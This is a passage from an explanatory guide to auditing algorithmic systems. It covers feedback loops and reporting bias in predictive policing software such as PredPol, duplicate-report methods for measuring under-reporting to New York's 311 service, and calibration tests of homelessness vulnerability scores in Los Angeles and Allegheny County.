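The area without an officer cannot gain a ball, however much crime it has. An uneven start can therefore persist even if crime is equally common in both areas, as in the earlier example of benefit checks, and luck in the early draws can also tilt the mix. The outcome is worse if crime rates differ slightly. Ensign and colleagues proved that with a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B tends towards 100%.

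Suppose, as a simplified example, that a police force has 1,000 patrols a month to divide between areas A and B. It starts with 500 in each, then divides them each month in proportion to the crimes recorded in each area the month before. Officers find a crime on 10% of patrols in A and 11% in B.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
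| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

If patrols should match crime, month 2 has exactly the right split. But the force can't know this, and it shifts patrols further toward B in response to its next batch of records. By month 25, B has eleven times as many recorded crimes as A, and an analyst who saw only the records would conclude that crime in A had collapsed.

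How fast this happens depends on how much history the software uses. If the force kept every record and began with 100 from each area, B would take about 134 months to reach even 60% of the patrols. An audit in the first few years might therefore find only a slight imbalance. Commercial software usually uses a limited window of recent data, so the imbalance can grow faster.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away records from heavily patrolled areas. If police go to an area 90% of the time, they should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. To see why this works, let *x* be A's share of patrols, and *a* and *b* the chances of finding a crime in each area:

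chance of adding a record from A = *x* × *a* × (1 − *x*)

chance of adding a record from B = (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x*

Both lines contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so records now accumulate in the ratio *a* to *b*, wherever the patrols go. In month 10 of the table, the force would keep about 21 of A's 30 records and 23 of B's 77, restoring the true ratio of 10 to 11.

An auditor can make the same adjustment by dividing crimes found by patrols made. In month 10 that gives 30/298 and 77/702, or 10% and 11%. This requires logs of where officers went, and it assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both areas, which may be false if officers search people more readily in one of them. An area that gets no patrols produces no records to adjust, which is one reason to send a few patrols at random.

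Calls from the public weaken the feedback loop, because people can report crime where no officer is present. Ensign and colleagues ran their model on two areas of Oakland, California, where estimated rates of drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the area with the higher rate. When the model used only incidents discovered by police, it sent 100% there. When public reports are given equal weight, their formula sends about 60%, which removes most of the error. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. In separate simulations with a commercial algorithm, runaway feedback remained a risk even with many public reports.

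### From the Oakland simulation to real predictions

The commercial algorithm came from PredPol, the company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and supplied Plainfield's predictions. PredPol divided a city into boxes 500 feet across and scored each one using the type, place and time of past crimes. The expected rate in a box at time *t* was

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + sum over past crimes of *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

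Here *μ* is the box's usual rate, and each past crime, at time *tᵢ*, adds a boost that fades over time. The size of the boost depends on *θ* and the speed of fading on *ω*. The developers borrowed the idea from models of earthquake aftershocks. The formula does not include ethnicity, but it has no way to separate crimes from records of crimes.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) were the first to show what this could mean in practice, by comparing Oakland's drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived. They made the estimate by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

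Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. In another test, they assumed that extra patrols raised recorded crimes in the targeted places by 20% and fed those crimes back in. The algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further and further above its forecasts for the rest of the city.

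This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not use these predictions. The survey measured drug use rather than dealing, and national patterns may not fit one city. But only an enormous error in the estimates could account for a 200-fold difference in arrests. PredPol objected more convincingly that it had told police not to use the software for drug offences or arrests, which is the use the simulation tested.

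Some police forces ignored that advice. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of PredPol's actual predictions, which Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server linked from a Los Angeles police web page. The data included nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey. The reporters limited their analysis to the 38 American cities and counties for which they had at least six months of predictions, 5.9 million in total.

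They counted the predictions in each census block group and compared the count with the median for the jurisdiction. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in block groups with fewer predictions than the median. The same was true of Latino residents in seven jurisdictions and of Black residents in four. In 33 jurisdictions, most households earning under $45,000 lived in block groups with more predictions than the median.

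Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so the reporters also looked inside 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had been stable since the 2010 census. In 36 of them, the predictions fell most often on blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents, a disparity that comparing whole block groups had missed. Block-group results could also mislead in the other direction. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions that seemed to target affluent white neighbourhoods were for the car parks of shopping centres and sports fields.

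This analysis shows who would have borne the burden if police had followed the predictions, but not whether crime justified it, because the reporters had no independent measure of crime. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that residents of neighbourhoods with more boxes "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". Those residents may have suffered more crime, or they may have reported a larger share of it. The second explanation has some support. The Markup notes that an American government survey found in 2012 that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than white and richer ones to tell the police.

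### What the Plainfield test measured

Predictions are hard to check against later crimes because, if police patrol a predicted location and nothing happens there, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the crime. The reporters asked all 38 police forces for patrol logs, and only Plainfield supplied enough to use. Officers there had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and the department said those visits were coincidences. Because Plainfield had ignored the software, deterrence could not explain the software's failed predictions there.

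The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a lenient test of the software's predictions. The reporters enlarged each predicted box to 600 feet and counted a hit if the right type of crime occurred there at any time during a shift of nearly 12 hours. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 were right (0.6%). For burglary, the rate was 0.1%. When the reporters counted any crime as a hit, 18% of predictions succeeded.

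The hit rate makes the software look even worse than it was. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in the period. If each could match only one prediction, a perfect forecaster making as many predictions would have had a hit rate of only 1.4%. A better measure is the share of crimes that the software anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. To judge that figure, an auditor would want to know how many crimes would have fallen inside the same number of boxes if they had been chosen from a simple map of last year's robberies and burglaries.

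Counting unreported crimes would still leave the software's hit rate low. Nationally, victims reported about 41% of violent crimes in 2019. If the software had predicted unreported crimes as well as reported ones, its hit rate would rise from roughly 0.4% to about 1%. The Plainfield results are therefore good evidence that the predictions were of little use there, but they don't show whether errors fell more heavily on one neighbourhood than another.

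### When victims do not report equally

PredPol's defenders argued that burglary and robbery records avoid the feedback problem because they come from victims, not patrols. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested what happens if the records do come from victims, but victims in some districts report less often.

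They used Bogotá, Colombia, because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and had published results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents said they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims had told the police. In Usme, 9% had been victims and 33% of them had told the police. Police records would therefore contain about 23 victims per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 30 in Usme, although people in Usaquén were twice as likely to be victims.

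The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, deleted the unreported incidents, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model selected 50 hot spots, the one-kilometre-wide squares with the most predicted crime. Usaquén got only 20% as many hot spots as its true crime warranted, while Kennedy, a district where 28% of victims reported, got 126%. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. A simpler model, a moving average of past crimes, produced similar errors.

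This simulation did not feed the effects of patrols back into its data, so unequal reporting was enough to cause the harm. Residents of Kennedy would have seen more police than crime there warranted, and victims in Usaquén would have gone without protection.

One remedy is to divide each square's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes and, by chance, victims may report none in one and three in the other. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 0.13 gives estimates of 0 and 23, so a chance difference in reporting looks like a real difference in crime. Fixing this would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

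An auditor should not guess which way reporting bias runs. Akpinar and colleagues reviewed American research and found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and the rate at which crimes there are reported. In one study, assaults in which both victim and offender were Black had the highest reporting rate, at 44%, compared with 25–33% for other combinations. An auditor who assumes that people who distrust the police always report less could "correct" the records in the wrong direction.

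### What the field trials could detect

The strongest evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had spare time during their shifts. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes.

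Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, although the total for each division stayed the same or fell slightly. The researchers attribute the increase inside the boxes to the algorithm's success in finding places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions. In the third, Foothill, the rate was 8.5% on the algorithm's days, compared with 14.9% on the other days.

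Random assignment makes this trial better than any simulation for testing whether the software changed who got arrested. But the trial compared the software with analysts who worked from the same division's crime data. If those data overstated crime in Latino neighbourhoods, both maps could have sent officers there too often, and the trial would have found no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues say they could not test whether arrests were biased to begin with.

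The trial also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. It could not detect a slow feedback loop either, because crimes recorded on the algorithm's days became part of the history for both maps. Dividing arrests by recorded crime does not help if the crime records are uneven too.

The Markup points out that PredPol's founders carried out this research. But one of them also led a 2018 study which found that Latino residents of Indianapolis would have received two to four times as many patrols as white residents if the city had used the software. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap that made the predictions somewhat less accurate, but PredPol did not adopt it. MacDonald said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

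A later study, Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), compared boxes that police patrolled with similar boxes that they didn't. It covered an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people, where PredPol's daily maps began to include burglaries in November 2019. This moved the boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones without showing them to officers, so Jabri could see what happened in places that officers would have patrolled under the old settings.

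Police presence reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime moved to nearby streets. It also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence and in traffic cases. The gap for violence grew because arrests of white people fell. There is weaker evidence that the traffic gap grew because arrests of Black people rose. These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles result, because replacing an analyst with an algorithm may leave the ethnic mix of arrests unchanged even though sending police to a box, by either method, affects groups differently.

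When records understate crime in a neighbourhood, its residents also lose the benefits of patrols. Hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on the few places with the most crime, has one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026). In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues cite, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

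The evidence that prediction software improves on an ordinary crime map is much weaker. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. R Street Institute also cites a 2024 review which found that only six of 161 studies of place-based prediction met the strongest standard of evidence. The institute puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category.

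British police use similar methods widely. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 forces had used geographic crime prediction, and argued that it sent officers back to areas they already policed heavily. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on places with the most reported crime. That is reasonable if reported crime is a good guide to actual crime, which is disputed. In 2026 the government announced funding for PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing. Such a centre could check the records once for many forces, which would probably not do it individually.

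### Using duplicate reports to measure silence

For some problems, an agency can separate reporting from need using only its own records. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) developed a way to do this for New York City's 311 system, which receives over three million reports a year. They worked with the city's parks department and studied 223,416 requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020.

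Their idea was to use duplicates. The first report of a fallen branch proves that the branch is there. Any further reports show how quickly people in that neighbourhood report a branch that definitely exists. The method has four steps:

1. Start a clock at the first report of each incident.
2. Stop it when the agency inspects the tree or begins work, or after a fixed maximum, such as 100 days.
3. Count the further reports while the clock is running, leaving out repeat calls from the same person.
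4. Divide the total number of further reports by the total time on the clocks.

The result is the reporting rate, *λ*. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average delay before the first report is 1/*λ*. The count must exclude the first report, because every incident in the database has one. The observation period also must not end just before the second report, or the count would always be zero.

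Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 50 known fallen branches, and the clocks run for a total of 500 days in each. Residents of the first send 100 further reports, so *λ* is 0.2 a day and a branch lies for five days on average before anyone reports it. Residents of the second send 25, so *λ* is 0.05 a day and the average delay is 20 days. Under the same assumptions, the chance that nobody ever reports a problem lasting *T* days is e^(−*λT*). A branch that lies for ten days therefore has a 14% chance of never being reported in the first neighbourhood and a 61% chance in the second. The second neighbourhood probably has many more fallen branches, although the city knows of 50 in each.

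The researchers fitted a more complex model that accounted for the type of problem, the tree's condition and the inspector's risk assessment. The table shows the estimated average delay before the first report.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewer or pavement, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

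Reporting was even slower in Brooklyn than in Queens, but faster than average in Staten Island. The differences between smaller areas were larger, with reporting rates about three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer and whiter, and in those with more graduates. The other patterns remained after accounting for density. In Chicago, where the researchers analysed over 900,000 reports about streets and water, reporting also varied widely between neighbourhoods, but some of the links with income and other characteristics differed from those in New York.

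A simpler audit that only counted incidents per tree would have missed this. Liu and colleagues found that residents of the areas with the highest counts were, if anything, slightly slower to report. A city that took a high count as a sign that residents report problems readily would have misjudged many neighbourhoods.

Slow reporting was only part of the delay. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from the incident to the completed repair was about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city was slow to respond, so a campaign urging people there to call 311 would have achieved little. An agency that knows which stage is slow has several options:

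- Rank jobs by when the problem probably began. At present a report from Queens joins the queue behind a later problem that someone in Manhattan reported sooner.
- Speed up inspections and repairs in neighbourhoods where reports arrive late.
- Send inspectors to look for problems in places with low reporting rates, without waiting for a call.

The parks department was considering all three when the study appeared. Liu and colleagues estimate that cutting inspection and repair times to a day each would bring Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island level with Brooklyn. To match Manhattan, the city would also have to find problems sooner.

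The method only works for problems that several strangers can see and report separately. It could work for crashes or other emergencies with several independent witnesses, but it does not work for bed bugs in a flat and would not work for most burglaries. The agency also has to keep duplicate reports, which some systems may merge or delete. The fitted model assigns about two-thirds of incidents to a class that attracts no further reports, and it uses the same share for the whole city, so the comparisons between neighbourhoods are more dependable than the exact number of days. The researchers did test their estimates against storms, when they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

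### Matching the check to the record

Because each method works only for certain kinds of record, an auditor should first find out how an incident gets into the database.

| How the incident gets recorded | Example | What can distort the count | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers find it | Drug possession | Where police patrol and whom they search | Divide finds by patrols; compare with a health survey |
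| The victim reports it | Burglary, assault | Willingness to call the police | Survey victims in each district |
| Any passer-by can report it | Fallen tree, pothole | How many people pass by and call | Use duplicate reports |

Databases that mix reports from police officers with reports from the public need to be split by source before any of these checks. Plainfield's crime reports did not show who had reported each incident, so nobody could have split them using those files alone.

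Where no local survey exists, an auditor can compare an area with others like it. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that finds areas with similar patterns of recorded crime, then looks for any whose reporting differs from that of its peers. The method does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records. Because it uses those same records to choose the peers, it also cannot detect under-reporting shared by a whole group of similar areas. It is best used for deciding where to fund a survey.

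An auditor who can do none of this can still work out how unequal recording would have to be to explain a gap. Suppose police record three times as many assaults per resident in one district as in another. If the true rates are equal, victims in the first district must be three times as likely to report. In Bogotá, the highest district reporting rate was about 2.5 times the lowest, so unequal reporting alone could not produce a threefold gap there. It could easily produce a 1.5-fold gap, so an auditor should not treat a gap that size as evidence that either district needs more police. Records that depend on patrols are much less reliable. Oakland's drug arrests differed 200-fold between areas where estimated drug use was about the same.

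## Testing whether a need score works equally for every group: housing and homelessness

After checking the records, an auditor can test the scores that a system calculates from them. A score that decides who gets help harms people who need help but score too low. In fraud detection, the concern is instead that people will be wrongly flagged.

Homeless services in the United States show the problem well, because federal rules make local agencies rank people by need. Since 2012, the Department of Housing and Urban Development has required areas that receive its money to use a standard assessment. In this system, called coordinated entry, people seeking long-term housing in an area join one queue. Staff score each person's vulnerability, and when a home becomes free, they usually offer it to the eligible person with the highest score. Permanent supportive housing provides a home with support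 services and no time limit, while rapid rehousing provides temporary help with rent.

There are far too few housing places for the households that need them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, about 800 places became available in 2019 and more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed for them, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

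### What the VI-SPDAT asks

For years the most common way to score people was a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which two consulting groups, OrgCode and Community Solutions, released in 2013. A case manager reads the questions aloud, asking whether the person has tried to harm themselves, exchanged sex for money, shared a needle or stopped taking prescribed medicine.

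The Los Angeles version for adults has a maximum of 17 points. Sixteen components are worth one point each, and people aged 60 or over get one more, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023). A component can cover several questions. For example, someone earns a single "risk of harm" point if they have been attacked since becoming homeless, or have threatened to hurt themselves or anyone else, or both.

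Small differences in score matter because staff start with the highest scorers. Fewer than 9% of adults who scored 11 were listed as matched to permanent housing and waiting to move in, compared with over 33% of those who scored 17.

People have good reasons to hide facts that would raise their score. They may expect a stranger to punish them for admitting to drug use, and case managers in Los Angeles were instructed not to volunteer the score or how it worked. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People* (2023) describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman who scored too low for housing while living in a shelter on skid row. A couple of years later she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted, and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score rose, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment.

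Researchers in Allegheny County compared people's answers with jail records and found that many who had been in jail had said they had not. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) reports early evidence suggesting that these omissions were not random. If one group leaves out more than another, its scores will be too low even if every case manager follows the script.

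### Lower scores for Black and Latino people

The Markup used a public records request to obtain the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority's (LAHSA) assessment data for January 2016 to October 2022. After removing families, the reporters had 139,931 assessments and compared how often each group scored in the highest priority band.

| People assessed | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
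| Adults, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Under 25, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

The gaps remained after the reporters accounted for age, sex, veteran status, year and part of the county. No single question caused them. On every component, Black adults were less likely than white adults to earn a point, with the largest gap on substance use (24% against 35%). Among young people, the largest gap was on mental health (30% against 45%).

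Other places had similar gaps. A 2019 report by the consultancy C4 Innovations, cited by The Markup, found lower scores for people of color in four counties. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) found that Black single adults in Allegheny County averaged 7.5, while white single adults averaged 8.4.

LAHSA acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" in the scores but said they did not appear in housing placements. An earlier LAHSA report found that, compared with their shares of the homeless population, Black people were slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programs and Latino people slightly underrepresented. The Markup could not check whether scores affected placements, because the data gave only each person's latest status and didn't separate people the agency had housed from those who had found a home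 themselves.

A group can have a lower average score without being under-scored. Black people make up about 9% of Los Angeles County's population and 30% of its homeless population. If poverty and discrimination push more Black people in otherwise good health into homelessness, their average score should be lower. To find out whether the scores are wrong, an auditor has to look at what happened to people after they were scored.

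### The calibration test

A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score have the same risk, whichever group they belong to. The test works like this:

1. Choose serious outcomes that someone other than the assessor records, such as death, repeated emergency care or jail.
2. Take people assessed long enough ago for a full follow-up period, such as 12 months.
3. Sort them by score, using bands as narrow as the numbers allow.
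4. In each band, work out the share of each group that had the outcome.
5. Compare the groups within each band. If one group did worse at the same score, the tool under-scored it.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each group has 1,000 people, and those who score 8 or more go to the front of the queue.

| Score | Group A: people | Had the outcome | Group B: people | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
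| 0–3 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |
| 4–7 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| 8 or more | 200 | 60 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 1,000 | 220 (22%) |

Group B had more bad outcomes than group A but half as many people at the front of the queue. Bad outcomes were also more common in group B within every score band. Group B members who scored 4–7 had the same risk as group A members who scored 8 or more, so the tool made 300 people wait behind others at no greater risk. Of the people who had a bad outcome, 82% in group B had scored below 8, compared with 67% in group A.

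Chance could produce a gap like this if the groups were small. In the middle band the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points. With a tenth as many people, the margin would be about 21 points, and the gap could not be distinguished from chance. Differences in death rates are even harder to detect because death is rare. About 1.5% of the adults in Allegheny County's original data died within a year of assessment. An auditor would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 50% higher in one of them.

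Housing can distort the comparison too. If a home keeps people out of hospital, high scorers who got one will look as if they were never at much risk. And if white people got homes more often than Black people with the same score, their better outcomes would make it look as if the tool scored Black people too low, even if it was accurate. An auditor can leave out everyone who was housed, but the people who remain may be unusual. The usual correction gives more weight to unhoused people who resemble those who got homes. Someone who had a 75% chance of a home counts as four people, because only one in four people like them went without. This works only if the records include the information staff used to decide who got a home.

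The outcomes may also be biased. Jail bookings depend partly on where police patrol, which could make a heavily policed group look under-scored. Emergency visits can make a group with little access to transport look over-scored, because some people who are very ill may never reach a hospital. An auditor should run the test separately for each outcome, and trust a gap more if it also appears in deaths.

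### What Los Angeles found and changed

LAHSA and its partners had already commissioned researchers to study the tool. The CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) linked 71,747 assessments from 2015 to 2018 to county records for the following two years. Working with community advisers, many of whom had been homeless, the researchers counted someone as vulnerable if they experienced any of five events: emergency or inpatient care, a mental health crisis admission, jail or probation, a substance use diagnosis, or death.

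They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. The VI-SPDAT's AUC was 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, which covered 1,495 people, found that scores did not significantly predict returns to homeless services, while Petry, Hill and colleagues found that people with higher scores returned to homelessness more often. Even if the scores help predict returns, they predicted serious harm very poorly in Los Angeles.

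To test fairness, the CESTTRR researchers looked back at the scores of people who had an adverse event. They turned each score into a probability of such an event, *p*, and averaged 1 − *p* across those people. For example, if the tool had put the risks of two people who ended up in hospital at 30% and 50%, the average miss would be 60%. The VI-SPDAT's average miss was 54% for white people, 5.9 points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people.

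This measure can differ between groups even if a score is perfectly calibrated, because a group with fewer bad outcomes will usually have lower scores among its vulnerable members too. That does not seem to explain the difference here, because the CESTTRR team reports that Black and Latino clients generally got lower scores even when they were more likely to have an adverse outcome. But adverse outcomes included jail and probation, so unequal policing may account for part of the gap.

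The researchers then built a shorter questionnaire. A model built only for accuracy had an AUC of 0.64. Adjusting it for fairness lowered the AUC to 0.60 but cut the racial gaps to under one point. The model needed only nine questions, and community members added others they thought important, bringing the total to 19, down from 35. Under the new instructions, case managers should not use the survey at a first meeting, and some questions now include a promise that answering yes will not lead to punishment.

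Being detained for more than 24 hours in the past six months earns five points on the new form, while most answers earn one. The weight is high because jail counts as a harm, and it could favour people who live where police make more arrests. The researchers calculated the new weights from answers to the old wording. If people answer the new questions more openly, the weights may no longer fit, so LAHSA would need to repeat the fairness test on answers to the new form. The pilot tested whether people found the form acceptable, and its 49 clients were far too few for a fairness test.

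By then OrgCode had told communities to phase out the VI-SPDAT. In December 2020 it said that many had used the tool in ways it never intended, and that arguing over its merits distracted from housing people. Community Solutions had warned in 2016 against letting a score replace human judgment. Los Angeles was still using the old scoring in February 2024, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024), although it had stopped requiring scores for interim housing and time-limited subsidies.

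### Allegheny County's use of official records

The CESTTRR researchers also built a model that used both county records and survey answers, and its AUC was 0.83. Allegheny County had already replaced the VI-SPDAT in August 2020 with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which calculates a score from the county's records on health care, jail, courts, child welfare and past homelessness.

The original AHA combined three models, which predicted whether, in the next 12 months, a person would be admitted to hospital for mental illness, be booked into jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times. Each model gave a score from 1 to 20, which the county converted into up to five points. The county then added up the points and divided people into ten equal groups, with group 10 at the highest risk. People in the top group were about twice as likely to die within a year as everyone else,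 which is useful evidence because the models had not been trained to predict death.

The developers left out future homelessness because they could observe it only when someone used a shelter or met an outreach worker. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) reports that the old AHA predicted homelessness with an AUC of 0.54, so for five years the score used to allocate homes was barely better than chance at identifying who would remain homeless. An update in 2025 made homelessness half of the score and raised the AUC to 0.68.

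Before launch, the auditing firm Eticas found no large differences between racial groups that it considered discriminatory. But it found that the model slightly under-protected women and advised Allegheny County to watch for this, according to the county's Department of Human Services (*DHS's Response to Eticas' Report*, 2020).

The developers also simulated who would get the same 415 places for single people under each tool. More than half the places, 239, would go to different people. Black people would get 203 places under the AHA and 127 under the VI-SPDAT, but 56 fewer people with long histories of homelessness would get a place under the AHA. Black families would also get 14 fewer of the 192 family places under the AHA, a loss that an audit of single people alone would have missed.

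The 2025 update shifted places from women to men. Women's share of the top score among single people fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of the high-priority family group fell from 83% to 71%. The county attributes this to men's higher risk of homelessness (38% against 26%) and concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". That conclusion is hard to accept given how far women's shares fell, particularly after the warning from Eticas. The homelessness label can also miss people who avoid shelters, and if women avoid them more than men do, the model will underestimate women's need.

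The county says the update performed better than the VI-SPDAT for all races and outcomes. Its methodology report gives each race's share of the top scores, but not how people of different races with the same score fared afterwards. These calibration figures are worth publishing, because a tool can be more accurate for every group and still under-score one of them. The FAQ says the model does not use race, but the methodology report lists race and ethnicity among the 30 demographic features considered, 29 of which went into the homelessness model.

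### People with few records

A score based on records has its own gaps. Someone who has just moved to the county, or who avoids doctors and social workers, may have almost no file and therefore appear to be at low risk. The health data also leave out care paid for by private insurance.

Allegheny County uses a short questionnaire, the Alt-AHA, for people with too little history in its records. The county expected to need it in about 5% of cases. Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between 2018 and 2022, and found that after the launch, staff used it for 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients. White clients more often had thin records, partly because fewer of them had lived continuously in the county.

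Staff use the higher of a person's two scores, so the questionnaire can only raise someone's priority. White clients were assessed with it twice as often as Black clients. Among those assessed, 30% of white clients and 15% of Black clients later enrolled with a housing provider. The numbers are small, and part of the gap may come from eligibility rules, since more of the white clients had been homeless for a long time.

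This helps explain why the enrolment gap between white and Black clients did not close after the switch to the AHA. Enrolment rose from 17.6% to 23.3% for white clients and from 14.5% to 19.5% for Black clients. The gap remained even though the two groups had similar AHA scores, and similar enrolment rates when staff used only those scores. The pandemic began just before the switch, so Cheng and colleagues cannot be sure how much of the change the AHA caused. Still, an audit of the model alone would have missed the disparity that came from the backup questionnaire.

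The check for thin records is also crude. It tests whether the county has had an identity number for the person for at least 90 days, so somebody with an old number and almost no records can pass. A better audit would count the records behind each score and run the calibration test separately for people with few records. If their outcomes are worse than their scores predict, the county could offer the questionnaire to every low scorer with few records.

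### Individuals or whole neighbourhoods

Agencies can also help people before they lose their homes, for example by knocking on doors to tell tenants about rent assistance. They can visit every building in the worst neighbourhoods, or use a model to choose buildings across the city. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who pays the RENT?*, compared the two approaches. Their measure, the Relative Efficiency of Non-Targeting, is

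RENT = evictions reached by canvassing whole neighbourhoods ÷ evictions reached by targeting, with the same budget

A value below 1 means that targeting reaches more. The result depends on how risk is spread and what travel costs. Suppose each visit costs 1 unit and moving to a new neighbourhood costs 3. In a neighbourhood with 100 buildings, ten of them high-risk, visiting every building costs 103 and visiting only the high-risk ones costs 13. For the same money, targeting could cover the high-risk buildings in nearly eight such neighbourhoods. If moving costs 50, the totals rise to 150 and 60, and targeting could cover only two and a half neighbourhoods. If every building is high-risk, the two policies are the same.

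In earlier theoretical work, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt found that targeting individuals was worthwhile only when inequality between areas was low and the budget was large. But they left travel out of their model and assumed that an agency serving a whole area could already skip the best-off people.

Mashiat and colleagues used the Mallows model, a way of shuffling a ranking, to vary how concentrated risk was. They began with the riskiest buildings all in one neighbourhood, the next riskiest in another, and so on. A parameter *φ* controls the shuffling, from 0 (none) to 1 (completely random). In a simulated city of 600 buildings, targeting gained little until *φ* was close to 1. They then estimated *φ* for St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the country, and got values of about 0.99 or more. They concluded that eviction risk was widely spread even there.

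That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the same *φ* shuffles the ranking more thoroughly in a small city than in a large one. It moves a building by roughly 1/(1 − *φ*) places. At *φ* = 0.998, that is about 500 places, which is enough to scramble a ranking of 600 buildings almost completely, but not a ranking of the thousands used to represent St. Louis.

In the test on actual evictions, which does not depend on the simulation, targeting reached substantially more evictions in nearly every comparison. The exception was in St. Louis County, when the budget was small, travel costs were very high and canvassers had to visit the riskiest buildings first, wherever they were. The data covered about 26,800 residential properties in the city and the surrounding county, and evictions from November 2022 to January 2023. If a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%, a budget large enough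 to canvass three county neighbourhoods would prevent 67 evictions with targeting and 12 without. The 30% is an assumption, since the study did not measure whether visits prevent evictions.

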